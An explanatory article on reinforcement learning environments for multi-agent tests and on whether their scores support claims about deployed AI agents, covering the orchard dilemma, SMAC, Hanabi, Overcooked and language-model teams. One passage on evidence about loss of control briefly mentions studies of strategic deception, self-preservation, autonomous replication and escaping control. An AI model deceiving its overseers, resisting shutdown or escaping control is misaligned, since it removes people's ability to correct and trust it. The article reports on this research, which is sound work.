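# Reinforcement Learning Environments as Tests of Multi-Agent Behaviour, and What Their Results Say About Deployed AI Agents

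## What these environments are and what is inferred from them

A reinforcement learning environment is a computer program that simulates a small world for an artificial agent to act in. The program gives the agent an observation, accepts an action, and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the action served the task. Researchers train agents in these environments and test them, alone or in groups, to see whether they share resources, coordinate, beat an opponent or keep a machine running steadily. The agent may be a small neural network that has learned only one game, but increasingly it is a language model of the kind that companies connect to email, code and payment systems.

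People often treat the results as evidence about agents outside the simulation, where the tools, money and counterparts are real. Whether this is justified depends partly on how the simulation works and partly on the reasoning used to get from its scores to claims about the real world.

### The loop of reset and step

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The agent acts and collects reward without being shown the right move, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The *state* is the complete situation of the simulated world at one moment, such as the position of every piece and the cards in every hand. The *observation* is what the agent sees, which is often only part of the state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

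Most environments of this kind offer the same two calls to the program that runs the agent. The first, `reset`, puts the world into a starting state and returns the first observation. The second, `step`, takes an action, moves the world forward, and returns the next observation, the reward, and whether the run is over. One run from reset to end is called an *episode*.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the two calls mathematically. A reset draws a state s from a distribution μ of starting states and returns an observation O(s). A step with action a draws the next state s′ from the transition function T(s, a), then returns O(s′) and the reward r = R(s, a, s′). This structure is a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because the agent receives O(s) rather than s itself, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the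 current state and action.

A learning algorithm tries to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode. Often it counts later rewards for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here t is the current step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ can change behaviour considerably. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "larger" or "smaller" after each guess. With lower values of γ, the model learned to use fewer guesses, down to about the 5.6 (log₂ 50) required by the best strategy, which is to halve the range each time. With γ = 1, a late success counts as much as an early one, so discounting no longer rewards speed.

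How an episode ends also affects what an agent learns. Towers and colleagues distinguish *termination*, where the environment reaches a final state, from *truncation*, where a time limit cuts the episode off. In their example of a racing car, if the episode terminates after the last lap, the best policy may be to cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a second later, because nothing after the finish affects the reward. If the episode is only truncated there, the algorithm estimates the rewards that would have followed, and the car learns to drive as if the race continued. So part of what looks like an agent's character in a test, such as haste or care for the future, comes from settings the researcher chose.

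### From Gym to language-model agents

Before 2016, researchers had several collections of environments, including one of old Atari games and one of simulated robots. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put environments like these behind one interface, with a website where users could post results. Two of its design decisions lasted. Every environment had a version number, so that a change to the environment could not alter the meaning of a score without users noticing. Gym also standardised only the environment and left the agent's design open. Any program that could turn an observation into an action would work, which is why a language model could serve as the agent years later.

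Gym had no hidden test set, unlike ordinary machine learning contests, where contestants never see the test answers. Agents were trained and scored in the same environments. Brockman and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and asked users to publish their code so that others could judge whether an algorithm had merely fitted itself to the task. They listed tasks with several agents and operation on real robots as future work. In 2022, *Unified Distributed Environment* still described Gym as a single-agent toolkit.

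Gym still became widely used. In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) counted 669 installable software packages that depended on it. Maintenance later moved to Gymnasium, a fork (a separately developed copy of the code) under the Farama Foundation. Gymnasium keeps the reset and step functions and clearly separates termination from truncation.

Most recently, developers of tests and training environments for language models have adopted the interface. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of text games with a Gym-like interface, which grew to 74 games: 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. Models play online against other models or humans, and a rating system updates each player's score after every match. GEM, by Liu and colleagues, adds mathematics, programming, web search and work in a computer terminal. Liu and colleagues also had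 to decide what counts as one action when the agent produces text, a question that older environments never raised. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, an episode runs to thousands of steps and nobody can say what reward a single token deserves. If the whole conversation is one action, single turns can't be rewarded separately and discounting has no effect. They chose to treat each complete reply as one action.

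OpenEnv is closer to real work because it wraps terminals, browsers and other tools in isolated containers behind the same calls. Meta's PyTorch team and the software company Hugging Face launched it in October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) proposed that developers train and then deploy an agent in the same environment. In June 2026 a committee of companies that includes Nvidia took over coordination, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). A common interface removes one difference between test and deployment, but the people, stakes and unexpected events an agent encounters can still differ.

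### Several agents in one environment

The first release of Gym did include the board game Go, with a fixed program called Pachi as the opponent. For the learning agent Pachi was simply part of the world, like gravity in a robot task. A different model becomes necessary once several agents choose for themselves, each with its own view and its own reward. The usual one is the partially observable stochastic game. In the version that Terry and colleagues set out, it consists of:

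- a set S of states, with a starting state s₀;
- N agents, and for each agent i a set A_i of possible actions;
- a transition function P(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to a_N;
- for each agent a reward function R_i(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′);
- for each agent a set Ω_i of possible observations, and a function O_i that gives the probability of each.

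The transition function P and every agent's reward function R_i take the whole list of actions as input, so an agent's reward depends on what the others do. If the others are still learning, the results of the agent's own actions can change over time even though the environment's program stays the same.

In this model all agents move at once. That suits a group of robots but is clumsy for chess, where the program would have to supply a dummy move for the player who is waiting. PettingZoo, the multi-agent counterpart of Gym, therefore has agents act in turn by default. Its method `agent_iter` gives the agent whose turn it is, `last` returns that agent's observation and the reward it has accumulated since its previous move, and `step` takes its action. `step` doesn't return the reward because the other agents' moves may still change it. For simultaneous games, PettingZoo has a second, "parallel"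 interface, which takes all the agents' actions in one call and returns their observations and rewards.

Terry and colleagues prove that the turn-based and simultaneous forms can represent the same games. To play a simultaneous game in turns, the program collects the N actions one after another, then resolves them together in one further step. Each action must stay hidden from the other agents until all have acted. They compare this to a card game in which each player in turn lays a card face down, and then all the cards are turned over. Code that instead resolves "simultaneous" moves one by one can favour the agent listed first, which is one of several faults in environment code that distort scores.

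For example, in a small harvesting game, two agents, A and B, share an orchard that can hold 12 apples. At each step, each agent asks for either 3 or 5 apples, and its reward is the number it gets. If together they ask for more apples than there are, they split the available apples equally. The number of apples left then doubles, up to the limit of 12. The episode lasts three steps.

After the reset, both agents observe 12 apples. Suppose A asks for 5 and B asks for 3. In the parallel interface, one call submits both actions. The transition function subtracts 8 apples and doubles the remaining 4 to 8. The call returns a reward of 5 to A and 3 to B, and both now observe 8 apples. In the turn-based interface, A acts first, but the program waits to apply A's request until B has chosen, so B still sees 12 apples when it chooses. Removing A's apples at once would change the game, because B would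 see 7.

Over a full episode, an agent can be restrained (always ask for 3 apples) or greedy (always ask for 5). Two restrained agents find the orchard full at every step and get 9 apples each. If only A is greedy, the pair strip the orchard at the second step, and A ends with 10 and B with 6. Two greedy agents take 5 apples each, then split the last 4, and finish with 7 each. This is a *social dilemma* because each agent gets more by being greedy whatever the other does (10 instead of 9, or 7 instead of 6), yet both get less when both are greedy than when both are restrained. Discounting at γ = 0.9 sharpens the dilemma by raising A's gain from being the only greedy agent from 1 apple to about 1.4.

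The reward rule alone makes the orchard a dilemma. The table shows the returns of A and then B under three different rules, with the orchard and the two policies unchanged.

| Policies of A and B | Each keeps its own apples | Both receive the joint harvest | Each receives its own apples minus the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| restrained, restrained | 9, 9 | 18, 18 | 0, 0 |
| greedy, restrained | 10, 6 | 16, 16 | +4, −4 |
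| greedy, greedy | 7, 7 | 14, 14 | 0, 0 |

When both agents receive the joint harvest, their interests are *shared*. R_A equals R_B, restraint is best, and any remaining difficulty is in coordination. When each receives its own harvest minus the other's, their interests are *opposed*. Their returns always sum to zero, so greed cannot lower their total. The original rule gives *mixed* interests, which partly align and partly conflict. PettingZoo includes all three kinds, from robots that carry a package together to multiplayer Atari games. The finding that agents "learned to cooperate" is much weaker under a shared reward than under mixed interests, where an agent has to give up some of its own reward to cooperate.

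### From a score to a claim about the world

Suppose a language-model agent plays the harvesting game with a copy of itself and averages 8.6 apples per episode, close to the 9 earned through steady restraint. Someone concludes that the model is cooperative and would deal fairly with other firms' agents over a shared water supply. That conclusion depends on three inferences, each of which can be wrong even if the other two are right: that the score is reliable, that it measures cooperation, and that the cooperation carries over to deployment.

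*Reliability* is the easiest of them to deal with. A score is reliable if repeating the test would give nearly the same number. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1 apple, an average over 100 independent episodes has a standard error of 0.1, and 8.6 is clearly better than 8.0. Over four episodes the standard error is 0.5, and the difference could easily be luck. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement was moderate, about 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

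Running more episodes reduces the random error in a score, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) treats that problem as a systematic error, one that pushes the score away from its target every time. The relevant idea is *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, which they call *constructs*. Cooperation, deception and strategic skill are also constructs.

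The psychologist Samuel Messick named two ways for construct validity to fail, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates for tests involving AI. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or its score may depend on something else. The harvesting game covers restraint, for example, but does not test whether an agent keeps a promise or helps a partner at its own expense. An agent might also collect few apples because it wrote its action in a form the program could not parse, or score well because its training text described the game. Guertler and colleagues found this second problem in TextArena, where some models gave away their own cards or roles during play, so a low rating can reflect both poor strategy and failure to understand the rules. TextArena nevertheless derives scores for skills such as "Bluffing" and "Persuasion" from a weighted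 average of ratings over games with those labels. The labels are a reasonable guess at what the games demand, but they need separate evidence that the games measure those skills.

One kind of evidence is a pattern of correlations between test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard checks. Tests of the same construct should correlate strongly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different constructs should correlate less (*discriminant validity*). If models that do well in one bluffing game also do well in every other bluffing game, that supports the claim that the games measure bluffing. But if those models do equally well at Sudoku, the "bluffing" score may just measure general ability.

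In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected that a few influential benchmarks were being treated as measures of progress towards general ability, which they did not measure. Bean and colleagues (2025) found that 78.2% of the benchmarks in their review defined the property under test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They also found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

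A test with these flaws can still be useful, because validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, and a modest interpretation may hold even if a broad one doesn't. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes that the wider the gap between what a test measured and what a claim is about, the stronger the evidence must be. In its example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. In the orchard, little beyond enough episodes is needed to show that a model asks for 3 apples when it plays a copy of itself. Showing that the model is cooperative would also require testing it in other games, with other partners and with temptations of other sizes.

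The claim must also specify whether it concerns *capability* or *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. More capability never hurts, so the standard model of a test item has the chance of success rise steadily with ability. But an agent can have too much of a propensity, such as restraint. An agent in the orchard that asked for a single apple each time, if the rules allowed it, would never endanger the trees, but two such agents would earn 3 apples each instead of 9.

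Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built a model for this. For a system with propensity θ and an item that tolerates propensities between b_l and b_u, the chance of success is

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where σ is the logistic function, a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The first factor punishes too little of the tendency and the second too much. The constant a sets how sharp the edges are, and A scales the peak to 1. If b_u goes to infinity the second factor drops out, and the ordinary ability curve remains. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards or away from traits such as risk aversion. They found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held out, and that propensity and capability together predicted better than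 either alone. That is encouraging, though the benchmarks consisted of easy multiple-choice questions, a long way from an agent that acts over many steps.

Claims about what an agent can do need different evidence from claims about what it tends to do. One genuine success shows that an agent can do something, but one failure shows much less because, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes, an agent can have a capability without displaying it. The program around the model, a badly worded prompt or a tendency not to use the skill could each hide it. To show what an agent tends to do, a tester must let it choose between actions and count how often it chooses each one. The count applies to the conditions of the test, and nobody knows in advance which of those conditions affected the result.

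*External validity* is whether a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained. Some psychologists, including Messick, treat it as part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues separate the two, which is more useful for simulated worlds because a game may measure restraint well among orchard agents yet predict nothing about water contracts. Even a small change of conditions can matter. In an OpenEnv environment where agents manage calendars, success rates were roughly 90% on explicit tasks and around 40% on ambiguous ones, according to OECD's *OpenEnv*, a catalogue entry that the organisation does not itself vet. Human requests are often ambiguous, so an agent that looked dependable on the explicit tasks would be less dependable in an ordinary office.

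Direct evidence on this last inference is scarce. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) used the validity types of Salaudeen and colleagues to rate 19 studies of the properties that most worry safety researchers, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. No study reached high external validity. The ratings rest on the judgement of three of the paper's authors, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer systems may behave differently. Uuk and colleagues add that better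 evidence on the most dangerous properties may be unobtainable, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape control would itself be irresponsible. They stress that weak external validity is not evidence that the danger is absent.

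## Tests of cooperation when agents share a goal

The simplest tests of cooperation give every agent the same reward, as in the version of the orchard where both agents receive the joint harvest. Researchers model these tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (*Dec-POMDP*), in which each agent acts on its own limited view and a single reward function R(s, a₁, …, a_N) serves the whole team. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses such tasks partly because they are easier to score than tasks with conflicting interests, where an agent's result depends on which opponents the tester picked.

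An agent that stood idle in a winning team receives the same score as the agent that did the work, so the learning algorithm reinforces the behaviour of both. The problem of working out how much each agent contributed to the shared score is called *credit assignment*.

A high team score can reflect good coordination, or one or two skilled agents whose teammates contribute little. A common way to measure an agent's contribution is to compare the team's result with what it would have been without that agent. Two greedy agents in the orchard each receive a team reward of 14. If B had asked for nothing, A would have picked 5 apples at each of the three steps, or 15 in all. So B lowered the harvest by 1 apple and still received a reward of 14. The weakness of this comparison is that its result depends on the partner. A restrained B adds 9 apples beside a restrained A (18 instead of 9), but only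 1 beside a greedy A (16 instead of 15).

### StarCraft battles won without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was for years perhaps the most popular test of this kind. It uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy. The 14 scenarios range from battles between evenly matched squads to one in which six units must hold off 24 in a narrow corridor.

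At each step, an agent sees the distance, position, health, shield and type of each unit within a radius of 9, and the last actions of teammates in that range. It can't tell a teammate outside that radius from a dead one. It can move, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a radius of 6. The team earns points for damage and kills, plus a bonus for victory. *Shapley Machine* (2025) gives typical values of 10 per kill and 200 for winning, rescaled so that the highest possible return is 20. The main score is the win rate, and running out of time counts as a loss. To win, units usually have to concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, without firing more shots than they need to kill it. In some scenarios they must also lure enemies into a chase while staying out of reach.

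The learning algorithm may use information about the whole battlefield during training, but in the test each agent has only its own view. By 2022, agents trained with the best algorithms won nearly every battle in most scenarios, which looked like good evidence that they had learned to work as a team.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether the agents needed to see the battle. They used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train policies that received only the agent's identity number and the current time step. These *open-loop* policies could not react to events in the battle. In several scenarios, including one with eight units on each side, the open-loop MAPPO policy did as well as the policy with full observations. In others it won often, but less often than the policy with full observations. The open-loop approach failed to learn a good policy in only four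 scenarios.

This worked because the units always started in the same places and the enemy followed a script, so each battle unfolded in much the same way. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this by hiding every feature of the battle and predicting a trained QMIX team's estimates of future reward from the time step alone. The error was less than 10% in all but two scenarios.

A high win rate on SMAC therefore shows that training found a set of actions that fit together, but not that the agents noticed what their teammates were doing and adjusted to it, because a memorised sequence can also win. The ordinary policies performed better overall than the open-loop ones and may have used their observations, but the win rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

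SMACv2, the replacement that Ellis and colleagues built, randomises unit types and starting positions for every battle and gives each unit type its true sight and attack range. The open-loop policy failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO still learned but rarely won when 20 units faced 23.

A harder setting makes teammates depend on each other's information. The first agent to spot an enemy is sure of seeing it from then on, but a random draw decides whether each teammate can see it too. Both algorithms struggled to reach even modest win rates when the draw always failed, but came close to solving some maps when it always succeeded. The gap between these results is better evidence about coordination than either win rate alone, because both conditions require about the same fighting skill.

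The problem goes beyond StarCraft. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios. Memory should help an agent work out what it can't see, but it reliably raised the return in only 43% of the scenarios. The researchers also measured how agents' actions depended on one another, and found that coordination often consisted of simultaneous actions that happened to fit, with little sign that one agent was responding to another's earlier behaviour. The audit tested two standard algorithms, so a better one might still benefit from memory in the same scenarios.

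### The lever game

Even agents that respond to each other may have learned to work only with their training partners. In *self-play*, an agent trains and plays with copies of itself, while *cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. The levers have no labels, so the players cannot tell the nine apart.

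Self-play training settles on one of the nine, and the pair scores 1 every time. A second training run does the same but may settle on a different lever. If each of the nine is equally likely in both runs, the expected cross-play score is

9 × (1/9 × 1/9) × 1 = 1/9 ≈ 0.11.

An agent that always picks the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 both in self-play and with any separately trained agent that follows the same reasoning. Ranking agents by their self-play scores therefore puts them in the wrong order for play with new partners. However, an agent that always picks the 0.9 lever earns nothing when paired with an ordinary self-play agent.

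Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method, *other-play*. In each training episode, the program relabels the interchangeable parts of the game separately for each agent, so that a private agreement such as "always the third lever" becomes worthless. If π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, J is their expected return and φ is a random relabelling, the method looks for the policies that maximise

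E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

In the lever game, the solution is to choose the 0.9 lever. The main limitation is that the designer has to tell the program which parts of the game are interchangeable, and for most real tasks nobody has a list of those parts.

### Hanabi

The same problem appears on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Giving a hint uses a token from a limited supply, and the hint points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey extra meaning, such as "play this card now", which requires a convention.

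Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a strong self-play method called SAD, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Lack of skill can't explain the drop, since they played almost perfectly with their own partners. In one pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

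Other-play, with the five colours treated as interchangeable, raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Adding to other-play an extra training task, in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable, raised the cross-play score further, to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Players kept their points after losing all their lives. The usual rule scores those games as zero, which would lower both averages.

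The self-play agent in this experiment had scored 20.99 in cross-play with partners that differed from it only in their random seed. With people, it scored less than half that. A cross-play score therefore depends heavily on how different the partners are, and near-identical partners make the test easy. *Held-out partners*, which the agent has not trained with, are a stricter test if they differ enough from the agent. Melting Pot, a suite that includes many games with conflicting interests, relies on them.

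### Overcooked and human partners

Much of the research on cooperation with human partners uses Overcooked, an environment based on the video game of the same name. Two cooks share a small kitchen. In the version that *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup. Both receive the same reward for each soup. If they try to step onto the same square, neither moves.

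Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) introduced the environment in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained one set of agents through self-play and related methods, which assume that the partner is optimal or similar to the agent. They trained another set with a simple model that imitated human play. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than the agents trained with it. The same pattern appeared, less strongly, in a test with real people. The agents trained with the human model did better because they adapted to what their partner did.

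Later studies found that varied training partners help only if they include the kinds of behaviour people show. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with many different partners, all of which had learned to make the highest-scoring soup. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports better results with CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent on different conventions. In one layout, a kitchen with a central obstacle, people paired with an expert human partner averaged a score of 3.25, and CoMeDi was the only agent to beat that average, by a narrow margin (p = 0.045).

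A self-play agent sees only the situations that its own habits produce, so it may do badly with a new partner because the situation is unfamiliar rather than because it coordinates poorly. For example, it may not know what to do if a partner leaves an onion where it has never seen one. *OvercookedV2* (2025) tested this by adding unfamiliar situations to the training. Separately trained agents then worked together successfully in the original kitchens, which suggests that most of the earlier failures came from gaps in individual experience. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the original tasks do not strictly require tight coordination, and that simple methods do well on them. Each cook can see the whole kitchen and can often make progress alone.

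The original Overcooked is therefore a reasonable test of whether an agent can handle a partner's unfamiliar behaviour, but a weak test of whether two agents can agree on a convention. OvercookedV2 addresses this with kitchens where one cook has information the other needs. In some, the pair must work out a signal while playing, and the training methods available in 2025 mostly failed there.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

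Language models have read a great deal about how people signal to each other, which might give them an advantage here. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this in games simple enough to show exactly where coordination broke down. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light or leave it off without losing points, or she can sacrifice 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. There are also small rewards for giving up.

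If the players have agreed on what the light means, they earn 10. If they are strangers with no such agreement, Bob has to guess, and the expected score is ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Gemini 3 Pro still used the light, with "on" meaning cat, while GPT-5.2 read "on" as dog, and each model's written reasoning treated its choice as the usual or natural one. When paired with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Both models had high failure rates in seven of nine such games.

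A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game, and both models then scored 5 every time. But it also made them too cautious. In a ten-round version, where players can learn a code in the early rounds and use it later, the instruction cut Grok's average from 95.8 to 50 because the model kept giving up points for certainty in every round.

Language models also lagged in full Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues report that the best agents in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) averaged around 15 points, while experienced human players score above 20 and the best specially trained agents above 24. The language models had help from a program that worked out what hints logically implied, and they kept their points after losing all their lives.

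Then, on 30 November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with newer models. The model worked through a standard coding *harness*, the program that lets a model edit files, run code and see the results. It was given the rules and the goal of coordinating with unknown partners, and it wrote a program to play the game instead of choosing each move itself. It tested the program in self-play and revised it, without access to the internet, the simulator's source code or other runs. Chirra and colleagues then paired the finished programs from six separate runs.

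The table compares the results with those of earlier agents. The OvercookedV2 figures are averages over six kitchens, and a negative score means that penalties exceeded the rewards for soups served.

| Test | Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever game | self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Lever game | other-play | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hanabi (maximum 25) | SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hanabi (maximum 25) | SAD with other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
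| OvercookedV2 | self-play | 171 | −17 |
| OvercookedV2 | programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| OvercookedV2 | programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

In OvercookedV2, the new programs score only slightly higher than the older agents in self-play. Almost all of the improvement is in cross-play, so it reflects better coordination rather than better cooking. In one kitchen where partners have to form a convention during play, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 218 in cross-play, compared with 23 for the best earlier method. The new programs also led in Yokai, another cooperative card game. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, they scored 6.9 in cross-play, while human pairs averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

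The cross-play scores in the table still come from runs of a single model, which may agree because they share the same habits. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, worked well with itself in the cat-and-dog game because it always chose the same arbitrary code. But Chirra and colleagues also found that programs by models from different companies were compatible, and that the results held in newly designed kitchens, which is the best evidence against memorisation. GPT-6 Astra's failure to name any of the six original layouts is weaker evidence, because a model can use what it has read without being able to name it.

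Hanabi was more difficult, and the programs fell short of the best trained agents in both self-play and cross-play. When Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use, the resulting programs beat earlier methods as partners for a bot that follows those conventions. An ordinary self-play agent, nudged during training towards the moves that a model's program would choose, was the best partner both for that bot and for bots trained on records of human games. Its success with human conventions is encouraging, but all of these partners were bots.

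It isn't clear why these results are so much better than those of Hayler and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later study. The later study used newer models and let them test and revise their programs, while the earlier models had to write a policy in one attempt. Newer models alone may not explain the difference, since Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

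Some tests that look similar do not require a model to understand an unfamiliar partner. In *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark inspired by Overcooked, the same model controls both cooks. A good score shows that the model can plan for two bodies, which is useful.

### Teams of language models

Teams of language-model agents can also talk, which removes much of the guessing. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such teams on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. Each task needs 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment. In one, a lumberjack has to supply wood to a woodworker, who makes sticks for a wizard's staff. The agents act in turn, with a limit of 25 to 55 rounds depending on the task. They can't see each other's observations, and they can coordinate only through chat. High-level commands such as "harvest" and "attack" handle the details of movement and combat,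 so skill at these affects the score less.

Each team used the same model in every role. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 52.0% of tasks, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini at 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B at 20.0%. All four are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current teams could do. Gemini completed more tasks than GPT-5 Mini while sending far fewer messages, 11 per task compared with 44. Many of Gemini's faulty messages were out of date, such as a request for sticks after the staff was finished.

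To measure who contributed, Shu and colleagues developed *Causal Collaboration Effectiveness*, or CCE. A language model acting as judge starts with the actions that completed the task. It then works backwards round by round, marking each earlier action that helped to make a marked action possible. If C is the set of marked actions and T is the set of all actions by the team,

CCE = |C| / |T|.

In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, so CCE was 44.4%. The same calculation for a single agent gives the share of its actions that helped, which can't be worked out from a team reward. The judge's decisions seem fairly consistent, since a human annotator agreed with 69 of 84 and two other judge models ranked the four teams in the same order.

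Gemini's average CCE of 0.320 mostly reflects its success rate, because every failed task counts as zero. Gemini's teams completed 52% of their tasks and averaged 0.609 on those, and 0.52 × 0.609 is about 0.32. Shu and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of Gemini's actions contributed to success is therefore misleading.

CCE also measures something different from comparing results with and without an agent. In the orchard, CCE would count every apple greedy B picked as a contribution to the joint harvest, even though A would have picked more alone. To find out whether an agent improved the result, a tester has to run the task again without it.

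Shu and colleagues made a comparison of that kind for whole teams. A single Gemini agent with all the roles and items completed 28.6% of tasks, and a team that could not communicate completed 22.9%. These percentages are impossible with 100 tasks but match 10 and 8 out of 35, so they probably come from a 35-task subset that Shu and colleagues used elsewhere. The normal team completed 19 tasks in that subset, or 54.3%. Communication therefore seems to help considerably, although the number of tasks is small. The team's advantage over a single agent is harder to interpret. If the lone agent had one action per round, as each team member does, it could also do much less per round than the team.

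Individual knowledge matters about as much as communication. When Shu and colleagues removed the documents that explain recipes and resource locations, the normal team's success rate on the subset fell from 54.3% to 29.4%. A team can therefore fail in AgentWorld because no agent knows how to make an iron bar or because the miner forgot to deliver the ore, and the success rate doesn't show which happened.

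Other tests separate coordination from skill more cleanly. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied only how the agents were coordinated. As their title suggests, a model can become good enough that teammates no longer help. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, used a trivial task in which each agent holds part of a list and the team must sort the whole list by exchanging messages or using a shared store. Success dropped sharply as teams grew. Agents lost track of the shared state, followed different conventions, or failed to agree on when to stop.

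## Tests of cooperation when interests conflict

If every agent receives the same reward, a bad result means that the agents lacked skill or failed to coordinate. When interests conflict, there is another possible cause: an agent may earn more by letting the others down. The standard model of this is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the numbers that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use, the payoffs to the row player and then the column player are:

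| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with greed in the orchard, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

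Game theorists label the four payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection), T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector). Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if

- R > P and R > S, so mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
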